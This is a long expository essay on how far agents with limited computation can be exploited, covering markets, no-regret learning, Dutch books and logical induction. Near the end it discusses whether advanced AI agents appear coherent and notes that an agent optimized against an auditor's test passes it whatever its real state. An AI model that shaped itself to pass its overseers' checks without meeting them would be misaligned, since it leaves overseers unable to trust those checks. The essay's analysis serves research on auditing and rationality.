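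Two BRIAs that play each other can also do much better than the minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" that, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma the players get $0.75 each if both cooperate and $0.25 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1 and the other player gets nothing. The maximin payoff is $0.25, but two BRIAs can cooperate in almost every round.

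The proof relies on a careful choice of test rounds. Say the two agents cooperate in 96% of rounds and always estimate $0.70. In each remaining round, one agent defects while the other tests every hypothesis that promises more than $0.70 and recommends the action the testing agent is taking in that round. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $1 gets only $0.25 in each test, so its record falls without limit and the agent may keep rejecting it, even though it would have been right in the other 96% of rounds. The criterion requires an agent to test hypotheses infinitely often, but it doesn't require the tests to happen under typical conditions.

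This differs from the better-known folk theorem for repeated games, in which players cooperate because they fear later retaliation. A BRIA doesn't look ahead, so retaliation can't deter it. It cooperates because its past tests have given it no reason to believe that defecting would earn it more reward.

### Choosing the best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed a different standard for agents with limited computation. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better in its environment. They contrast this with a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. They also reject choosing the best line of thought for each decision, because that choice also takes time, often more than the original problem. A designer can avoid this regress by choosing the program in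 advance. They find optimal programs for some simple machines with deadlines and illustrate the approach with a model of an automated mail sorter.

Bounded optimality applies from the first decision, while a BRIA's guarantees don't cover any particular round. But bounded optimality requires someone to find the best program. For a single choice between $0.60 and a distant binary digit of π, the best program has the right choice hard-coded, and a designer who can't compute the digit doesn't know which choice that is. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that their agents can be built in general but behave sensibly only in the limit.

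A bounded-optimal agent may also be easy to exploit. If exploiters are rare in its environment, the best program may spend no time guarding against them, and an exploiter who appears could pump it as long as its preferences contain a cycle.

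## Agents safe against weak exploiters and exposed to stronger ones

Economists call a market efficient if nobody can profit by studying its past prices. Hasanhodzic and colleagues propose a relative version, in which a market is efficient with respect to a given amount of computing time or memory if no strategy within that limit can make a substantial profit. A hedge fund can then profit from prices that a day trader with less computing power cannot exploit.

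### A pattern that takes three moves of memory to see

Suppose a price moves by +1 or −1 each day. The first three moves are fair coin tosses, and the fourth is their product. For example, if the first three are +1, −1 and −1, the fourth is +1. Each later block of four moves follows the same rule with fresh coin tosses.

A strategy that remembers only the last two moves can't profit. Nobody can predict the coin tosses, and just before the fourth move the strategy remembers the second and third moves but not the first. The first was equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the product of all three is too, whatever the second and third were.

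A strategy that remembers three moves can bet on their product. It is always right about the fourth move and right half the time about the other three, so over four days it averages 2.5 right guesses and 1.5 wrong ones. An agent that takes $1 bets on this price at even odds is safe from every two-move strategy but loses an average of $1 every four days to this three-move one. The construction works for a memory of any length m, with m + 1 coin tosses followed by their product, but the edge shrinks as m grows, to one net correct guess in every m + 2 moves.

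Counting the recent moves a strategy can see is an unusual way to measure a program's memory. With three bits of storage and almost no time, a program can also predict every fourth move by reading each move once and storing only its place in the group of four and the product so far. Whether the agent is safe from "low-memory" exploiters therefore depends on how memory is measured.

Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, ranks market participants by the type of machine they can run. The weakest is a finite-state machine, whose storage stays fixed however much data it reads. No finite-state bettor can grow its capital exponentially by betting on the digits 123456789101112…, formed by writing out the whole numbers in order, but a short program that can count predicts every digit. Weinberger concludes that real markets are normally efficient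 relative to the type of machine a participant can run, partly because routing orders between exchanges is PSPACE-complete. This hardness result is weak support for his conclusion, since a task can be very hard in the worst case while everyday prices still contain easy patterns.

In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2009) makes the bolder claim that prices can reflect all the information in their own history only if every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. The informal argument is that anyone can check a given strategy against past prices in one pass, but the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the length of the record. Maymin predicts that markets become less efficient as price records lengthen. But a large number of strategies doesn't by itself make a good one hard to find. A strategy that buys or stays out based on the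 last ten moves, each up or down, has 2^1,024 possible forms. Hasanhodzic and colleagues' method shows how to find the form that would have made the most correct calls on past data in one pass, by counting how often a rise followed each of the 1,024 possible runs of ten moves.

### Profits that weaker traders leave behind

Weak traders might be expected to make a market safer by using up its easy profits. In Hasanhodzic and colleagues' model, they can also create new profits for stronger traders. A trader who correctly predicts a move pushes it one unit closer to zero, and one who gets it wrong pushes it one unit further away. In a simplified version of their example, the price repeats this pattern, with fresh random directions each time:

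| Move | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Random |
| 2 | 30 | Same as move 1 |
| 3 | 40 | Random |
| 4 | 1 | Up if moves 2 and 3 went the same way, otherwise down |
| 5 | 1 | Random |
| 6 | 20 | Random |
| 7 | 30 | Up if moves 5 and 6 went the same way, otherwise down |
| 8 | 40 | Random |
| 9 | 1 | Down if moves 7 and 8 went the same way, otherwise up |

A trader who remembers one move can predict only move 2, while a trader who remembers two can also predict move 7. Neither trader can predict move 4 or move 9, because both come after a move of 30 and a move of 40 but require opposite bets.

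If the one-move trader goes first, it predicts move 2 correctly and shrinks it from 30 to 29, while move 7 stays at 30. The two-move trader can now distinguish the two halves of the pattern, so it also predicts moves 4 and 9, and its net correct guesses rise from two to four. If another two-move trader had gone first, it would have shrunk both move 2 and move 7 to 29, and moves 4 and 9 would have remained unpredictable.

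Counting correct guesses exaggerates this effect. The two-move trader's profit rises only from 60 to 61 units of price, because the newly predictable moves in this example are so small. If moves 4 and 9 had a size of 100, the profit would rise from 60 to 259.

Trading by a weak exploiter can also concentrate price changes. Hasanhodzic and colleagues describe a price that repeats the moves −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. After seeing −1 and then 1, a trader that remembers only two moves does best to bet on a fall, which is right two times out of three. If it makes the best bet every day, its trades reduce the six small moves to zero and increase the last from 2 to 3.

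The model assumes that traders act one after another and that the weaker one doesn't react to the stronger one. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend this by noting that some popular strategies change only once a month, which leaves faster traders plenty of time to respond.

### A secret that wins any number of bets

An exploiter with the same computer as the agent can still have an advantage if it knows a secret. In the earlier example of two 300-digit primes, the secret was the answer to one question. A problem from cryptography lets an exploiter use one secret to win bets on any number of questions.

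A number x is a square modulo N if some whole number's square leaves the remainder x when divided by N. For example, 13² is 169, which is 2 × 77 + 15, so 15 is a square modulo 77. The number 6 is not, because no whole number's square leaves the remainder 6 when divided by 77.

Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can check this quickly, because a number is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square modulo both 7 and 11. The nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 modulo 11. Dividing 15 by 7 leaves 1 and dividing it by 11 leaves 4, so 15 is a square modulo 77. Dividing 6 by either leaves 6, which is on neither list, so 6 is not a square modulo 77.

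The Jacobi symbol can be computed quickly without knowing the factors. For numbers that share no factor with 77, it is −1 if the number passes exactly one of the two tests, and +1 if it passes both or fails both. A number with a symbol of −1 therefore can't be a square, but a number with a symbol of +1 may or may not be one. For example, 15 and 6 both have a symbol of +1, but only 15 is a square. Of the 30 numbers below 77 with that symbol, 15 are squares.

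Suppose an exploiter secretly picks two 300-digit primes, p and q, publishes N = pq, and invites bets on whether various numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 are squares modulo N. Without the factors, nobody knows an efficient way to do noticeably better than a coin toss, and some widely studied encryption methods rely on there being none. So $0.50 looks like the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is a square. The exploiter can test each number in a fraction of a second by raising it to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p, which gives 1 for squares and −1 otherwise, then doing the same with q. It buys tickets on squares, sells tickets on the rest, and gains $0.50 each time. Afterwards it publishes p and q so that everyone can check the results.

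If the exploiter has to prove its claims, the agent can trick it into revealing a factor of N. Suppose N is 77. The agent secretly squares 13 modulo 77 to get 15, then asks for proof that 15 is a square. The exploiter might reply with 20, since 20² is 5 × 77 + 15. The difference between 20 and 13 is 7, which is a factor of 77. If the exploiter picks its root at random, this works half the time, whatever the size of N.

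As with the buyer who keeps picking the right digit of π, a long run of losses gives the agent good reason to stop trading, but the agent still can't tell which numbers are squares. A logical inductor's guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers only traders that are fixed programs, and this exploiter can pick new primes at random at any time.

### Bad loans hidden in a bundle

Buyers of complicated securities can lack both information and computing power. In 2009, Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge studied this problem for derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on other assets. According to Maymin's summary of their result, pricing one kind of derivative can take so much computation that the cost of one side knowing more than the other increases.

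A seller can bundle many assets, such as pools of loans, into derivatives. If the seller knows which assets are bad, they can pack them into a few of the derivatives, which are then much more likely to fail. Because each asset appears in several derivatives, the rigged ones share more assets with one another than chance would explain. A buyer with unlimited computing power could look for this cluster and refuse to buy it. But a real buyer has to search a large network of assets and derivatives for an unusually dense region, and nobody knows a fast way to do that when the seller has hidden the region well.

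The buyer could have all the documents and still overpay. Publishing more of the same data wouldn't help unless it revealed which assets were bad or made the cluster easier to find.

### An agent must out-compute the class it is safe from

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can't meet their standard using only the computing time that they allow the hypotheses. Recall that a BRIA has to test any hypothesis in its class that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. Suppose the agent itself runs within the time limit for that class. One of the hypotheses can then run the agent's program, find out which option it is about to take, recommend a different one and promise $1. The agent never takes the recommended option, so it never tests the hypothesis, and this breaks the definition. (The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below $1 in infinitely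 many rounds.)

Such an agent can fail the standard without losing money. It fails because it has never checked the promise of $1, but the promise may be false, and the agent may be right to ignore it. An exploiter can profit from extra computing power only if the bets are about something that the extra power can reveal, like the fourth move in the parity pattern.

The auction described earlier needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. For example, after t rounds its running time could exceed their time limit by a factor of ln(ln t), which is about 3.3 after a trillion rounds. The drawback is that new hypotheses have to join as slowly as this factor grows.

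So an agent can be safe in the long run from a class only slightly weaker than itself but have no guarantee against a slightly stronger one. These limits also ignore constant factors, so a hypothesis that takes ten times as long as another in every round can belong to the same class. The agent eventually covers both, but a real agent with a tenth of its counterparty's computing power can't rely on having done so by any particular date.

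The proof fails if the agent decides by a coin toss whose outcome the hypothesis can't predict. One protection that works against opponents of any power relies on secret coin tosses, though others are simpler.

### Refusing trades, wider spreads and loss limits

An agent that refuses every bet on whether a number is a square modulo an N chosen by someone else loses nothing to an exploiter who knows the factors of N. But it also gives up the income from customers who would have paid it to take such bets. Refusing trades therefore suits an agent with little to gain from trading better than one whose business is trading.

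An agent that wants to stay in business can set different prices for buying and selling. Suppose one customer in ten knows the factors of N, and the rest trade for reasons of their own, right half the time. The agent buys tickets at $0.50 − s and sells them at $0.50 + s. It makes an average of s from each ordinary customer and loses $0.50 − s to each informed one. It breaks even when

0.9 × s = 0.1 × (0.50 − s),

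which gives s = $0.05. The agent therefore has to buy at $0.45 or less and sell at $0.55 or more. If half of its customers were informed, the prices would have to be $0.25 and $0.75, and few ordinary customers would accept them. If all of them were, the agent could only offer to buy at $0 and sell at $1.

The agent can calculate this spread without knowing how powerful its exploiters are, because the worst case is an informed customer who is always right. But it needs to know how common they are and to limit how many tickets each customer can trade. Without a limit, an informed customer would buy a thousand tickets for every one an ordinary customer buys.

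Whether a spread narrower than this protects the agent depends on the exploiter's edge. In the parity example, a strategy that bets $1 every day makes an average of $0.25 a day, so a fee of $0.30 per bet would make it unprofitable. An exploiter who knows where each group of four days begins can bet only on the fourth day, win $1 for certain, and keep $0.70 after the fee.

A loss limit works against any exploiter, since an agent that stakes at most $100 in total can't lose more than that. But the agent may reach the limit through bad luck and have to stop trading with honest customers. A limit for each customer is weaker, because one exploiter may be able to open many accounts.

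Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule limits the operator's loss to $6.93 on a yes-or-no question that starts at $0.50, if the operator sets b at $10. To win nearly that much, an exploiter who knows the factors of N has to push the price close to $0 or $1, so the agent has in effect paid $6.93 for the right answer. That may be cheap for one important question, but the exploiter can collect the same amount again on every new number.

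### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret bounds protect an agent that must keep choosing. The agent's regret is how far its total payoff falls short of what it would have got by repeating the best single action in every round. Usually, the agent sees after each round what payoff every action would have given. It is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

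One simple method is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Each action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by e^(η × reward), where η is a small positive number and the reward is what that action earned in the round, between 0 and 1. The agent then picks its next action with probability proportional to the action's weight.

The bound comes from tracking the total weight. In a round in which the agent's average reward is r, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηr + η²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds with K actions, the total is at most K × e^(ηR + η²T/8), where R is the sum of the agent's average rewards. The total is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, e^(ηB), where B is what that action would have earned. Together, these facts give

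B − R ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which makes it √(T × ln K / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59 units, or 0.6% of the most the agent could have earned.

This holds even against an opponent that has unlimited computing power and knows the agent's program and all of its past choices, as long as the opponent can't see the agent's next coin toss before acting. In the earlier game, where the first player wins $1 if two coins match, an opponent who could predict a BRIA could win every round. Against Hedge, the opponent must show one side of the coin in at least half of the rounds, so always choosing that side would have earned at least $5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Hedge therefore earns at least about $4,941 on average.

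More generally, in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average payoff that a player can guarantee by randomizing. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) explains that a well-chosen strategy against a no-regret learner earns at least this value in every round, and that its total can't exceed the value times the number of rounds by more than the learner's regret. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that an exploiter needs little planning to come within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total. It can play the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

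The exploiter can often collect part of that regret as profit. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe one profit, proportional to 1/η, that comes from the learner's slowness to abandon poor actions, and another, proportional to ηT, that comes from its delayed response to changing play, as in rock-paper-scissors. These profits scale like the two terms in the bound, so a designer who changes η to reduce one increases the other.

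For this protection, the agent needs a source of secret randomness and, in the version above, information about what its other actions would have earned. The protection is also weak over short periods. Over 100 rounds the bound is about 6 units, or 6% of the maximum.

### How a simple price schedule exploits a no-regret buyer

The limit on the exploiter's profit applies only to zero-sum games. Trade usually isn't zero-sum, since both sides can gain from it, and a low-regret agent can lose a fixed amount per round when trading.

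*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller offers one item in every round. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, and is $0.25 in half the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter. If the seller charges a fixed price, it can make at most $0.25 a round, or $3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, which almost never picks an action whose total reward so far is well behind the best one's. Hedge is a mean-based algorithm, and so are several other common ones. The buyer keeps a separate running total for each of the three values. The seller gives the item away for the first 6,000 rounds to anyone who bids $1, then charges the full $1:

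| Rounds | Price | Buyer's behavior | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6,000 | $0 | Always takes the item | $0 |
| 6,001–8,000 | $1 | Always buys | $2,000 |
| 8,001–12,000 | $1 | Buys unless the item is worth $0.25 | $2,000 |

When the item is worth $0.25, the buyer gains $0.25 each time in the free period and then loses $0.75 each time it pays. Its running total for bidding reaches zero around round 8,000, and it stops. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer first gains and then loses $0.50 each time, so its total reaches zero only at the end, and it keeps overpaying for the whole second half. The seller makes $4,000 instead of $3,000.

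The buyer still has no regret. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer breaks even over the 12,000 rounds, which is as good as never bidding and no worse than always bidding. It would have done better to stop bidding halfway, but regret is measured only against repeating a single action in every round. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) explain that a learner's memory of earlier rounds can keep its choices far from the best response.

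A seller can take nearly everything by adding more options of this kind. Braverman and colleagues prove that against any mean-based buyer, some schedule earns the seller almost the full value of the items, which is $6,000 in this example. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to auctions with several buyers. In the single-buyer case, the seller fixes the schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works however the buyer's values are distributed. A buyer using the same algorithm that limits an all-powerful opponent to 59 units in a zero-sum game can therefore lose almost all its potential gains from trade to a seller who follows a fixed list of prices.

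*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) objects that such learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable, and that their predictability may benefit both sides. The example with three values gives this some support. The buyer ends up with about $1,500, compared with $3,000 under a fixed price of $0.25, $1,500 under $0.50 and nothing under $1. All three fixed prices earn the seller the same $3,000. The objection is much weaker against the schedules that leave the buyer with almost none of the items' value.

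### Learners that resist such schedules

A buyer can partly protect itself by never bidding more than the item is worth to it at the time. In the example, this rule reduces the seller's best revenue from nearly $6,000 to about $3,500. It needs no computation and no knowledge of the seller. But it makes the buyer miss some real bargains, including most of the free items in the first 6,000 rounds.

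Braverman and colleagues also describe an algorithm for the buyer that prevents any seller in this setting from making much more than the $3,000 from a fixed price. At each value, the algorithm has low regret towards fixed bids and towards the buyer's own behavior at lower values. A buyer with a value of $0.50 that had copied its behavior at $0.25 would have stopped around round 8,000 and kept some of its gains.

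For ordinary games, economists compare the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an exploiter can't get more than this in the long run from a no-regret learner with only two actions. With more actions, it can get more from some mean-based learners. (The buyer in the auction has only two bids, but it can choose a different one for each of three values, which gives it eight possible plans.)

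Deng and colleagues show that a stricter standard, no swap regret, restores the limit for any number of actions. An agent has swap regret if it could have done better by replacing every use of one action with another, such as playing C whenever it played B. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the exploiter's earnings may take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value, and that games with private information or several stages need even stricter conditions.

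An agent with this protection may miss an opportunity to lead. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms. In almost all games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, at least one player could earn more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

The exploiter's computational limits also give the learner some protection. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time exploiter can always come close to the best possible total against a mean-based learner, even if it knows the learner's exact algorithm. In some games, it falls short by at least a fixed amount per round. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had already proved this for Hedge against exploiters that don't randomize. The new proof covers many more learners and allows exploiters to randomize.

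The proof builds games from the hard problem of finding a large group of points in a network, no two of which are linked. In these games, the exploiter has to "activate" a point by steering the learner before it can profit from that point, and activating two linked points limits the profit. To earn close to the maximum, the exploiter would have to find a large unlinked group. This difficulty protects the learner only from the most profitable strategies, and only in games as complicated as these. It doesn't protect against the auctioneer with a free item and a price of $1, because that strategy doesn't require solving a hard problem.

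## Whether unexploitability by limited opponents is a kind of coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues propose that a rational reasoner with limited powers of deduction should have beliefs that no efficient program can exploit, much as de Finetti required beliefs that nobody could exploit. This is bolder than saying that an agent may want protection from exploiters, since an agent can want that without thinking it has anything to do with being rational.

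The argument that unexploitability by limited opponents is a kind of coherence has three premises. The first is that rationality can require of an agent only what the agent can do. The second is that no agent can avoid every Dutch book. The third is that an agent can avoid the Dutch books that limited opponents can find, and that it benefits from doing so.

An agent that prices tickets from a list of a thousand worlds is immune to every Dutch book that relies only on "and", "or" and "not". The premise that no agent can avoid every Dutch book does hold for programs that price sentences of arithmetic, because no program can be coherent about arithmetic. Suppose one were, and it priced each of the standard axioms at $1. A second program could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list while keeping the price of "everything on the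 list is true" above zero. The list would be consistent with the axioms and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, shows that no program can produce such a list.

There is also good evidence for the benefits. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that various writers had wanted in a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient. They designed their algorithm around only two of these, computability and resistance to practical Dutch books, and proved that it also has ten of the others, including calibration and approximate coherence.

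### Hacking's and Eells's proposals

The search for a weaker standard owes a lot to *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967). The paper takes up Savage's complaint that the classical theory would have a person compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Hacking's solution is to replace the logically possible worlds used in the classical argument with "personally possible" ones, which are those the agent hasn't yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. De Finetti's theorem still applies because it holds for any set of worlds.

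Suppose an agent prices tickets on A, B and C without noticing that C is the sentence "A or B". It has eight worlds to consider, and any prices between $0 and $1 are acceptable, even $0.70 for A and $0.20 for C. Once it notices what C means, only four worlds remain, and the price of C must be at least as high as each of the prices of A and B, and no higher than their sum. If the agent then learns that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain and C must cost exactly as much as A and B together.

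Ellery Eells reached a similar view through the history of science. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that astronomers knew about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it. The shift seemed to be strong evidence for Einstein's theory, yet a physicist already certain of the shift couldn't become more confident in the theory by learning about it. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells agrees with Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey that the new evidence was the discovery of a logical connection between the theory and the shift, which a logically omniscient physicist could never make.

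For example, a physicist might give the theory a 20% chance of being true, a 40% chance of implying the shift, and a 15% chance that both are true. On finding the derivation, the physicist should raise their confidence in the theory from 20% to 15/40, or 37.5%. By the classical standard, the original 40% was a mistake.

Eells thinks weaker axioms are desirable even apart from Glymour's problem, because no scientist's beliefs reflect every logical fact. Garber had suggested treating "A implies B" as a separate sentence that can have any probability, subject to the rule

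P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

Under Garber's rule, an agent that is certain of A and of "A implies B" must also be certain of B. This amounts to protecting the agent from exploiters who know only one rule of inference, modus ponens. Garber admitted that the rule would hold equally well if "implies" meant "and", and Eells argues that the approach needs more development.

### What a limit on the exploiter adds

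Hacking's standard can be too lenient. An agent that never thinks about logic rules out nothing, so the standard lets it set almost any prices. Hacking's reply uses a theorem by I. J. Good about the value of information. Suppose an agent gives a number a 50% chance of being prime and may take or refuse a bet that wins $10 if the number is prime and loses $10 if it isn't. If the agent doesn't check, the bet is worth nothing on average. If it checks first, it will take the bet only when the number is prime, which is worth $5 on average. If checking costs ten cents' worth of computing, an agent that refuses to check is being lazy and can fairly be criticized for it.

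The standard can also be too strict. An agent that knows a thousand separate rules about its tickets has ruled out every world that breaks any of them. To be coherent over the remaining worlds, it has to respect all the rules at once, which can mean solving a hard satisfiability problem. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed applying the requirements only within the limited language the agent is using at the time, but this helps only if that language is small.

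Limiting the exploiter's computation deals with this directly, because a Dutch book that takes too long to find doesn't count against the agent. It also constrains prices before any proof appears, as logical induction does for distant digits of π.

But logical induction doesn't answer Savage's original complaint. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't select which questions to work on, so it doesn't help decide whether a digit is worth computing.

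### Objections to the standard

An agent that declines all bets loses nothing to anyone. Defenders of the classical argument often answer that the bets only reveal a fault in the agent's opinions. Someone who would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and $0.60 for one worth $1 if A is false, values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20, even if no one offers the tickets.

This answer poses a problem for the limited version. If a Dutch book matters only as a sign of inconsistent opinions, one that takes a century to find is as good a sign as one that takes a minute. The limited standard makes more sense as a way to avoid losses, and it then applies mainly to agents that can't easily refuse bets. Many agents are in that position. For example, a farmer who declines hail insurance is in effect betting that it won't hail.

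The choice of exploiter class can also seem arbitrary. Why should an agent be safe from programs that take n² steps but not from those that take n³? The agent's own computing time sets an upper limit, because no agent can be safe on all questions from every opponent as fast as itself, but it doesn't determine which class to choose below that limit. I think this objection defeats the idea of a single line between rational and irrational agents. It has less force against reporting how much each class of exploiters could win from an agent.

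A more serious problem with a requirement that applies only in the limit is that nobody can use it to criticize today's prices, since a logical inductor may post absurd prices for any finite number of days and still meet the requirement. Hacking's standard applies today, but only to what the agent has already worked out. A cap on total losses, like the ones for the auction or for a short list of traders, covers the period in between and is probably the most useful of the three for a real agent.

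Another objection is that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on who lives nearby. Two agents with the same prices and the same evidence seem equally rational, even if one lives among mathematicians and the other on a desert island. The formal definition is consistent with this, because an exploiter class is a set of possible strategies, whether or not anyone nearby uses them. Who lives nearby does affect which class an agent has reason to worry about, but that is a question about safety, which an agent on a desert island can reasonably ignore.

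Finally, some incoherence is harmless. An agent may have inconsistent prices for tickets that nobody will ever trade, and correcting them would use computing time that it could spend on something else. A sensible norm has to balance the size of the possible loss against the computing time needed to prevent it.

### Degrees of incoherence

This comparison requires incoherence to come in degrees. Under the earlier measure of exploitability, an agent that moves all its prices a tenth of the way towards any coherent prices reduces its exploitability by at least a tenth. If it prices A and not-A at $0.60 each and lowers both to $0.55, its exploitability falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

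Its forecasts also become more accurate. A common score for forecasts adds up the squared differences between the prices and the truth values, so lower is better. This score falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether A is true or false. More generally, moving straight towards the nearest coherent prices, by Euclidean distance, improves the score in every possible world. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have argued from such results that an agent that can't be coherent still has reason to become less incoherent.

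Fixing one inconsistency at a time may not help. Suppose an agent prices A, not-A and "A and B" at $0.60 each. It notices that the first two add up to $1.20 and lowers A to $0.40. But "A and B" now costs more than A, although it can't be true unless A is. An exploiter can buy half a ticket on A, sell half a ticket on "A and B", and gain at least $0.10, the same guaranteed gain that was available before the correction.

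An agent can also become less exploitable by moving its prices towards those given by an arbitrary list of worlds, chosen without regard to most of its evidence. So unexploitability isn't enough for rational belief, whether or not the exploiter is limited.

### The argument that optimized agents appear coherent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues on Arbital that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to humans, who are limited observers.

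He begins by claiming that incoherence is costly. His example is a money pump in which someone spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up where they started.

Yudkowsky next argues that optimization tends to remove waste when a better alternative is easy to find. This can happen without anyone knowing theorems about coherence. The agent or its programmers may notice that it is wasting money, or a training process may reward it for wasting less. He concludes that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence in such an agent. If a violation is simple enough for a person to foresee, the agent has enough computing power to find it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it is worth removing.

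He also considers a stronger conclusion, that advanced agents will strictly follow some theory of rationality for limited reasoners, as far as humans can tell. He finds this plausible, but because nobody knows what the theory would be, he recommends relying on the weaker conclusion about prediction. Logical induction may be part of that theory, but its guarantees are about long-run behavior and don't rule out any particular violation.

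#### Is incoherence always costly?

Rohin Shah objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function, and Richard Ngo agreed. A creature that lies on the ground twitching may want to make that exact series of twitches, and the taxi passenger may enjoy the ride. Some preferences like this are ordinary. For example, a person may want to walk a whole pilgrimage route, not just reach the end. If preferences can be about entire histories, an observer who sees only behavior can never prove that an agent is incoherent.

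Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent may have preferences that its behavior doesn't reveal. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. If the program wants its user to have both money and access to a gym, but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change by its own standards, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

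I think this answers Shah's objection as far as the agent's own incentives go. It doesn't help the observer much, because the observer still has to know what the agent wants before calling anything a loss. For money pumps, it is often reasonable to assume that the agent wants money, since most agents can use it for something.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has raised a different problem, about agents that have no preference between some options. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with $1 less, but can't rank either against a holiday in Oslo. It might swap Rome for Oslo and then swap Oslo for Rome minus $1. It can prevent this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. So an agent can avoid this kind of pump without a complete ranking of its options, though it must remember what it has given up.

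#### Does optimization remove it?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions an agent must meet before it corrects its own incoherence. It must be able to detect the problem, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, want to fix it, and be able to change its preferences. An agent might not want to fix the problem if it decided that losing the money was good, since it approved of every trade along the way.

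Detection is the condition that depends most on computing power. AI Impacts notes that incoherence could be hard to detect when it lies in a logical relationship among all of an agent's preferences. In the example with red, green and blue options, finding a cycle would mean solving a satisfiability problem. Optimization that can't find such a cycle will remove it only by luck. This step therefore supports, at most, the claim that agents become coherent relative to what the optimization process, or the agent itself, can detect.

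Even for detectable problems, the strength of the pressure is unknown. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, as in the Allais paradox, but that computers have learned some things much faster than evolution did. She expects the pressure to make agents somewhat more goal-directed, but doesn't claim it will make advanced AI coherent.

Yudkowsky himself gives several reasons why advanced agents might not be coherent. An optimization process might systematically overlook some kinds of incoherence, and harmless incoherence might not be worth even a tiny amount of computing to remove. There may be an undiscovered alternative that is better than probability theory. Developers might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and then prevent it from improving itself. For reasons like these, he warns against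 any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents weren't coherent.

### When an observer finds no Dutch book

Yudkowsky's argument has one more step, which he calls implicit. If people can't predict any specific violation, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He says he doesn't know of a relevant case where this would fail.

In the earlier ring of 101 "differ" tickets, only someone who combines all 101 can guarantee a gain. The agent will appear coherent to a person who checks the tickets in groups of two or three, but a stronger exploiter can still take its money. The person's failure to find a Dutch book shows only that the agent is coherent relative to that person's means of searching.

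Treating the agent as coherent may still be the person's best way to predict its behavior, since they cannot tell which way to adjust the prediction for an inconsistency they cannot detect. But this gives them no reason to expect that the agent is safe from exploitation by others.

A failed search is also weaker evidence of coherence if the agent was optimized against the same search. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is coherent, and has a test that detects 80% of incoherent agents and never flags a coherent one. If the agent passes, the auditor's confidence should rise to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10), or about 83%. But if the developers had already used this test to remove every violation it could detect, the agent would pass whether or not it was coherent, and the auditor's confidence should stay at 50%.

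## Language models tested with limited Dutch books

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a probability for almost any claim. Anyone can treat these probabilities as prices for bets and search them for Dutch books. No money changes hands in these tests, so "profit" means what an exploiter would make if the model had to trade at those prices.

### How to read a model's prices

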